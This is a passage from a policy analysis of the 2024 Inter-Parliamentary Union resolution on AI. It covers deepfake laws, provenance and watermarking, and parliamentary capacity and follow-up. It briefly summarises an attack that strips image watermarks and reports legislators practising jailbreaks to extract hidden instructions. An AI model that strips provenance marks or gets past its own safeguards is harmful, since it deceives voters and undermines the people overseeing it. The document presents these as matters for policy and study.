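| --- | --- | --- | --- |
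| Chile, April 2025 | Psychological violence against women using technologies such as AI and deepfakes | Penalties up to 50% higher | Probably not, unless it amounted to such violence |
| Colombia, Law 2502, July 2025 | Digital identity fraud using AI, particularly deepfakes | Stronger criminal penalties | Possibly, if impersonating a candidate counts as identity fraud |
| Cyprus, March 2026 | Sharing AI-generated content that imitates a person's physical characteristics, or an artist's performance, without explicit consent | Civil and criminal remedies for victims | Probably, if a voice is a physical characteristic |

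Chile's amendment is the closest to paragraph 7 and to the concern about women in politics, but it raises the penalty for an existing kind of offence and leaves men unprotected. Colombia's law treats a deepfake as a kind of fraud, so it applies better to a scammer who clones a relative's voice to ask for money than to a political hoaxer who gains nothing directly. It also requires a public policy framework that includes detection technology and emergency response, which could both help during an election.

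The Cypriot law is the broadest of the three because it is based on consent, so a victim need not prove fraud, sexual content or violence. It also lets the victim act without waiting for a prosecutor. But it could also cover satire, since a satirist who imitates a minister is unlikely to get the minister's explicit consent. Whether it does depends on the statute's exceptions, and the tracker's summary mentions none. The summary also mentions only disclosure and dissemination, so the law may not meet the request in paragraph 10 to prevent the creation of intimate deepfakes.

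Some pending bills fit the election example better. Ireland's Protection of Voice and Image Bill, introduced in March 2025, would penalize unauthorized manipulation and distribution of someone's name, photograph, voice or video, especially for advertising or political purposes. A Finnish proposal would make it a form of identity theft to impersonate someone with manipulated images or video in order to deceive a broad audience. As the tracker describes it, the proposal doesn't include audio, so it might not apply to a voice recording. A Belgian bill of May 2026 would provide rapid civil remedies to remove, block or suspend sexual deepfakes.

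### The free-expression objection

Laws against election deepfakes restrict political speech when it matters most. They also require someone to decide what is deceptive, and an incumbent government may influence whoever decides. The resolution offers little protection against these risks. It doesn't mention freedom of expression, although Thailand proposed doing so in the preamble. Sweden's proposal to mention human rights instruments in the deepfake paragraph also failed. Thailand also wanted a paragraph against "political fake news", which governments that jail journalists for false news could have cited.

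A California case tested the objection. In September 2024 the state passed a law, AB 2839, against knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, including deepfakes of candidates, in the 120 days before an election. The law allowed parody only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the state. At the required size, the label would have filled his whole screen. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked all of the law except a requirement to label audio-only content on 2 October 2024, two weeks before the IPU Assembly adopted its resolution. He accepted that deepfakes pose serious risks but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary, and that people could answer false speech with more speech.

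In August 2025 Mendez struck the law down. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The ruling is a good argument against broad bans but a weaker one against a narrow ban. More speech is a reasonable answer to a parody posted in July, but a poor one to a convincing fake recording posted two days before the vote, because many people who hear it will not hear the correction in time. A legislature could prohibit only knowingly false content about when and how to vote or who is standing, and exempt satire. Such a law might survive even in the United States. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements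 and procedures. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn is close to that category, though not clearly inside it.

American law is also unusually protective of speech. Most other countries apply some version of a proportionality test, under which a narrow law with a short time window and quick access to a court is more likely to survive. A narrow law seems right in any case, because it covers the most clearly damaging deepfakes and gives officials the least room to decide what is true in politics.

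### How provenance tools work and fail

Paragraph 11 could refer to two different technologies. The first is signed provenance data. The best-known version is Content Credentials, an open standard that camera makers, software companies and AI developers support. When a camera or an AI generator creates a file, it attaches a record of what made the file and when. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record is genuine and that the content has not changed since. An editing program can add a signed entry for each change.

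The signature is hard to forge, but a screenshot does not carry the record, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated to users that the video was not real, and it did so in the video's description. A missing record doesn't show that a recording is fake, because most genuine recordings don't have one either. An intact record shows who signed a file but doesn't guarantee that the events in it happened.

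The second technology is watermarking. The generator changes the pixels or sound waves too slightly for a person to notice, in a pattern that detection software can recognize. Because the mark is in the content itself, it can survive a screenshot or compression that would destroy signed data, but someone who wants to remove it often can. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner built an attack that works on many kinds of image watermark without access to the detector or knowledge of the scheme. They reasoned that any robust watermark has to alter the strength of an image's spatial frequencies, meaning its coarse and fine patterns, so the attack disrupts those. It reduced the detection rate to 43% for the most resistant scheme they tested. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues found no audio scheme that withstood every distortion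 they tried.

Germany's compulsory watermarking would therefore have caught careless users of mainstream products more often than determined users. The person who made the fake withdrawal could have removed the mark or used a freely downloadable model that never adds one.

Signed data is more useful for confirming that a statement is genuine. If the candidate's campaign signed all its official statements and voters knew this, an unsigned announcement of her withdrawal would look suspicious. This works only if the campaign starts signing well before the election and platforms display the signatures. To act on paragraph 11, a parliament could begin by requiring platforms to preserve provenance data and show it to users, which would be cheap and would not restrict what anyone may publish.

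### Persuasion without fakery

Deepfake laws and provenance tools deal with content passed off as something it is not. AI can also influence voters by trying to persuade them in conversation, and a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate does not mislead anyone about the source of its words. A general-purpose assistant could influence voters covertly if its developer slanted its answers towards one side without telling users.

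Paragraphs 7, 10 and 11 cover neither kind of persuasion unless the content is violent, hateful or discriminatory. The transparency requirements in paragraph 5 could apply if a parliament used them to make campaigns disclose who runs a chatbot and what they have instructed it to argue. Recommendation 2 is a more direct basis for such a rule because it covers the use of AI in election campaigns, even when no content is faked.

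## The digital divide, parliamentary capacity and international cooperation

The other 15 operative paragraphs concern access to AI, parliaments' expertise, cooperation between countries, jobs and research. Most are so general that it is hard to tell whether anyone has acted on them. The main exception is paragraph 14, which lists what a parliament should build for itself.

### Who can use AI

In paragraph 2, the Assembly calls for urgent measures to bridge divides among and within countries in "digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills". These are separate problems. A town can have a mobile network but few residents who can afford a phone, and people who go online every day may still not notice when a chatbot is wrong.

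Speakers at the IPU Assembly in March 2024 put the number of people offline at 2.6 billion. The International Telecommunication Union's estimate for 2025 was 2.2 billion, more than a quarter of the world's population. Part of the difference comes from revised estimates, so the real fall was probably smaller.

Paragraph 2 is the only operative paragraph that contains the word "urgent", but it names no fund, target, deadline or payer. Romania wrote it, and the committee adopted it word for word. No amendment in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's compilation proposed a promise of money. Thailand came closest, with a paragraph urging governments to take "practical actions" to build AI capacity in developing countries. Nicaragua tried to insert the word "transfer" in several places, presumably to cover the transfer of AI technology to poorer countries. The committee adopted neither proposal.

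A parliament can supply the missing details through its budget and laws. In a country with poor coverage, it might require telecoms operators to pay into a fund for rural networks and set a date for connecting every school. In a donor country, it could ask how much of the aid budget goes to connectivity. Without such details, nobody can tell whether a country has followed paragraph 2.

Language is a barrier even for people who are online. A language model learns from text, so it usually works less well in languages with little digital text. In paragraph 12, which South Africa wrote, the Assembly calls upon parliaments to promote AI systems that protect linguistic and cultural diversity and take account of multilingualism in their training data. At a follow-up debate in Tashkent in April 2025, the South African delegate J.S. Mananiso said that the lack of AI in Indigenous languages shut out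 people with no schooling, according to the summary record (IPU, 2025).

Parliaments can help here because many publish laws and debates in several languages, and translated text is valuable for training AI models. An Indian delegate told the same meeting that her government funds BharatGen, a project to build generative models for Indian languages, and that India's parliament uses machine translation to publish documents in regional languages. A parliament with fewer resources could start by releasing its transcripts and translations in a form that developers can use.

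Paragraph 3 is about who takes part in decisions on AI standards and governance. The July draft insisted on perspectives from "every region of the world", but the adopted text insists on the equal participation of "all countries of the world" and the active presence of the Global South. The difference matters because a meeting with one African delegate would include the region but leave out more than 50 of its countries.

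The committee did not adopt Indonesia's proposal for dedicated consultations and regional forums, or the Russian Federation's proposal that countries' representatives join the committees and working groups that write international technical standards. A small country may have the right to attend such meetings but lack the money and experts to do so.

### What a parliament should build for itself

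In paragraph 14, the Assembly calls on parliaments to strengthen their capacity through training for members and staff, specialized bodies, policy dialogues with outside experts and companies, and exchanges with other parliaments. Romania proposed most of this text, and Thailand contributed the wording on sharing knowledge and good practices.

About 88% of parliaments report using AI, but their governance and capacity lag behind, according to preliminary data in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). Some members may not know that they use it. A. Williamson, a researcher at the IPU's Centre for Innovation in Parliament, told the Tashkent meeting about a parliament where most of the members asked had confidently denied using AI tools, although its web traffic showed that members were using them.

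Training can be practical. Hannah Blythyn and Adam Price, two members of the Welsh parliament (the Senedd), attended a conference on AI for parliamentarians in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. Their *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future* describes how participants practised "jailbreaking" a model, which means getting around its safeguards to reveal hidden instructions or produce harmful output. This exercise probably teaches legislators more about the limits of a company's safety promises than a lecture would.

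The Assembly did not specify what a specialized body should do. Thailand had proposed national parliamentary bodies that would, among other things, increase "parliamentary scrutiny of their government's algorithms". The resolution does not include that mandate, so a parliament can satisfy paragraph 14 with a study group that does not question ministers.

An existing committee with real powers may be more useful. The Australian senator Linda Reynolds told the Tashkent meeting that she had launched an inquiry through the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which oversees federal agencies. The inquiry found that agencies used AI inconsistently, including in programmes that transfer payments to and from citizens, and raised concerns about accountability. The government had not yet responded.

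Dialogue with companies carries a risk that the Assembly recognized in the preamble, where it expressed alarm at lobbying by big technology firms. Rempel Garner told the committee in April 2026 that industry still dominated the conversation about regulation. More meetings with companies could increase their influence over a parliament that has no advisers of its own. It makes sense to find independent experts, at universities or through other parliaments, before inviting the companies.

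Blythyn and Price argue that skills, confidence and political ownership matter more than money. They cite the European Parliament's first generative AI project, which a single staff member ran on a four-digit budget. This example is encouraging mainly for parliaments that already have good digital records and technical staff. Blythyn and Price also report a fear that richer states will build their own AI systems while poorer ones depend on tools they neither understand nor influence.

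Paragraphs 13, 16 and 17 are less specific. Under paragraph 13, parliaments should give AI debates high priority and keep their policies in line with advances in the technology. China added the condition that these policies serve human well-being and sustainable development. Paragraph 17 calls for continuing education for parliamentarians and others on the uses and risks of AI.

Under paragraph 16, which South Sudan proposed, parliaments should work with their governments to raise public awareness of AI's effects. But governments cause some of those effects themselves. A ministry that uses facial recognition on protesters is unlikely to explain the dangers well, so parliaments should also involve independent organizations.

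Four other paragraphs deal with skills and knowledge in the wider economy. Paragraph 8, proposed by Romania, asks parliaments to promote women's and girls' access to education, careers and leadership in science and technology. Paragraph 15, which combines Swedish and Bahraini proposals, calls for labour-market strategies, including training and support for people affected by automation. In paragraph 20, the Assembly notes the need for independent research on AI. The committee removed Sweden's condition that this research be free of "political or commercial interests or biases", which would have made the meaning of "independent" clearer. Paragraph 21, proposed by Bahrain, promotes sustainable research and development, particularly on epidemics, public health, education and climate change.

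### Cooperation without a common rulebook

In paragraph 1, the Assembly calls for more "multi-stakeholder" cooperation, in which companies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. This cooperation is meant to maximize AI's benefits, mitigate its risks and reduce technological disparities between nations. Germany wanted countries to work towards "a globally agreed upon and consolidated regulatory framework". The committee left this phrase out of paragraph 1 but used part of it in the preamble, where the Assembly expresses concern that no such framework exists. Paragraph 4 asks parliaments only to contribute to efforts to establish global standards and frameworks.

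At the Tashkent meeting, Lugangira made a good case for going further. She said that most AI companies are based in the Global North and comply with the rules there, but do not face similar rules in the Global South. She proposed global minimum standards for the safe use of AI, citing the mining industry as a precedent. P. Chetty, director of the think tank Research ICT Africa, told the same meeting that regulation had to be highly localized.

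These positions are compatible if the global standard is a minimum that countries can exceed. A global minimum would help small countries most, because a company can threaten to withdraw from one small market but not from every market at once. But a standard acceptable to every country might be very low.

### Paragraph 19 and the "decoupling" of AI

In paragraph 19, the Assembly urges parliaments and the IPU to "advocate against international decoupling of data sets and AI models". Decoupling means splitting a shared international technology system into separate national or regional ones. Developers in one country might then be unable to train on data from another, or people might be unable to use foreign models. The Assembly's aim is to prevent censorship and the "walling in" of individual systems, and to make AI inclusive and culturally open. For example, if a government allowed only models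 trained on approved texts, its citizens would get the approved version of their history and have no other model to compare it with.

Paragraph 19 is hard to apply to restrictions made for good reasons. A law that keeps hospital records inside a country separates data sets, but it may also protect patients, the kind of protection the Assembly wants in paragraph 11. The Indian delegate in Tashkent praised "data sovereignty" because it gives India more control over its digital resources. Paragraph 19 has no exception for privacy or security, so a parliament has to weigh it against other parts of the resolution.

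Germany wrote paragraph 19, and the committee barely changed it. Iran and the Russian Federation also objected to the division of the AI world, but for a different reason, and the committee left out the preamble text they each proposed. Iran wanted to express concern about disruption of the AI supply chain by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Russian Federation wanted to criticize sanctions on the supply of AI systems and "related technologies and equipment".

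The German wording is aimed at censorship, while the Iranian and Russian amendments were aimed at sanctions, mostly Western ones. But the adopted paragraph applies no matter who does the decoupling, so a Russian parliamentarian could reasonably cite it against a ban on exporting AI models to Russia. It covers only data sets and models, so it would not help against a ban on exporting chips. Leaving out computing power is a large omission for poorer countries too, since nobody can train or run a large model without it.

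China's draft export controls are a useful test. On 16 October 2026, about two years after the Assembly adopted the resolution, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

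The draft is in tension with paragraph 19 because a foreign company could need Chinese permission to run a restricted model on its own servers. But it falls well short of full decoupling, since foreigners could still use such models online and download those already released. Its effect depends largely on how often the ministry refuses a licence. Paragraph 19 does not cover the controls on computing clusters.

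Online access is also less secure than having a copy of the model, because the provider can end it. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* mentions a parliament that had seen a commercial AI model switched off with little warning. To act on paragraph 19, parliamentarians in any country that restricts AI exports could ask their government to name the specific risk that justifies each restriction and to publish the number of refusals.

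### A parliamentary voice at the United Nations

Governments negotiate most international agreements on AI, and parliaments often see the result only when they have to ratify or implement it. In paragraph 24, the Assembly invites the IPU to explore how parliaments could contribute to the AI processes of multilateral organizations. Romania's amendment had named one such process, the "future Global Dialogue on AI Governance", a UN forum that governments had agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact a month earlier. The final wording doesn't mention the Dialogue and is broader, since it also covers organizations outside the UN.

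The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the IPU co-hosted a side event there on parliamentary oversight. Speakers discussed how Jordan, Romania and the United Kingdom were dealing with AI, and argued that AI governance should not be left to technical experts (IPU, 2026).

That headline overstates parliaments' role, because a side event lets parliamentarians address an audience but gives them no part in negotiating what governments agree. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA) helped to organize the week's parliamentary events. Neither its *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) nor the IPU's account reports any change to a text or any formal role for parliaments in the Dialogue. Still, paragraph 24 invited the IPU only to explore, and the IPU did so.

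A national parliament can probably gain more influence through its own government. Before each session of the Dialogue, it could ask the responsible minister what position the delegation will take, and it could require a report afterwards. This also takes expertise, and the CPA reports that participants in Geneva said many parliaments lack it, particularly in developing countries.

### What followed the resolution

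Paragraph 25 urges parliaments and the IPU to stay focused on responsible AI "as a critical goal of their work". The IPU has done this fairly consistently, with a debate, a conference and a committee motion within 18 months. The effect on national parliaments is less clear.

The Tashkent debate on 8 April 2025 was the first formal check on the resolution's implementation. The IPU's *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025) allotted about an hour each to parliamentary action, international cooperation and the use of AI in parliaments. Delegations from nine of the 129 Member Parliaments at the Assembly spoke in the first hour. Several described government strategies or older laws, including Saudi laws introduced since 2007.

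Two speakers linked their work to the resolution. S. Ouedraogo of Burkina Faso said its adoption had prompted a debate in his parliament, and Reynolds said she had implemented many of its principles in her inquiry. These are politicians' own accounts, given to the organization that adopted the resolution, but they are more direct evidence of its influence than anything in the IPU tracker. Lugangira asked for AI to be on the agenda of every Assembly.

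The Kuala Lumpur conference, from 28 to 30 November 2025, brought together more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries. Its Declaration has 13 recommendations, which are often more specific than the resolution. The table compares some of them.

| Subject | Resolution | Kuala Lumpur Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital divide | Urgent measures on infrastructure, connectivity and skills (2) | Hold government to account for its national AI strategy, including skills and public digital infrastructure (Recommendation 8) |
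| Capacity | Training and specialized bodies (14) | Assess parliament's readiness and draw up a road map (1); give oversight bodies a mandate to scrutinize AI (6) |
| Public awareness | Cooperate with government to inform citizens (16) | Hold inclusive national dialogues on values and ethical limits (3) |
| Exchange between parliaments | Platforms for cooperation and sharing knowledge (14) | Help design a shared AI platform for parliaments (13) |

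The shared platform was added late at the Welsh delegation's request. It could help small parliaments that cannot afford to build their own tools, although the Declaration does not identify who would pay for it. The participants also wanted governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and on "red lines" that AI must not cross, neither of which is in the resolution.

Unlike the resolution, which has no deadlines, the Inter-Parliamentary Union's text of the Declaration sets deadlines for every parliament to report its progress, by 1 June 2026, and for the organizers to publish a status report, by 1 August 2026.

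One Member Parliament, Kenya's, sent a senator, a member of the National Assembly and two staff members to the conference, and the delegation reported back in February 2026. The Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) mentions the IPU resolution and reproduces the whole Declaration, with its deadlines. The delegation's conclusion favours a long-term road map for AI readiness, but it formally recommends only that the two Houses note the report and implement the conference's recommendations.

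Kenyan parliamentarians therefore had the information they needed, less than four months before the June deadline, but the report assigned no committee to act on it and proposed no budget or timetable. The Welsh report was more useful in this respect because it suggested that officials assess the Senedd with an IPU framework and return with priorities for the next 12 to 24 months.

The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights debated the resolution again in Istanbul on 18 April 2026 and adopted a motion by acclamation. In the IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee calls on Member Parliaments to take steps to implement the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, name people to take part in exchanges on AI, engage in international processes and strengthen their capacity. Naming people is the easiest of these to check, and it would give the IPU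 someone to contact when a parliament fails to report.

The motion gives the Declaration more standing within the IPU, but it is a committee's motion, and the Assembly only noted the committee's report (IPU, 2026). The duty to bring resolutions before national parliaments therefore probably does not apply to it. The committee did not repeat the June and August deadlines. It welcomed "significant action" on AI by more than 60 parliaments, but that phrase may overstate what they did if the figure comes from the tracker, where a policy discussion can count as action.

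The promised status report does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, though the organizers may have released it with little publicity. Without it, there is no public count of the parliaments that sent an update by 1 June, or summary of what they had done.

The IPU's autumn Assembly met in Arusha, Tanzania, from 5 to 9 October (BGIPU, *153rd IPU Assembly to convene in October in Arusha, Republic of Tanzania*, 2026). The new material on AI that autumn seems to have come from the IPU's leaders and staff, not from a vote of its members. Ackson, then still President, and other office-holders signed a statement that society must decide democratically which AI risks it accepts. BGIPU also announced an IPU publication on parliaments' role in addressing extreme risks from AI, including potentially catastrophic ones. According to BGIPU, the IPU used the *World e-Parliament Report 2026*,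 published in November, to encourage parliaments to set rules for new technology before deploying it.
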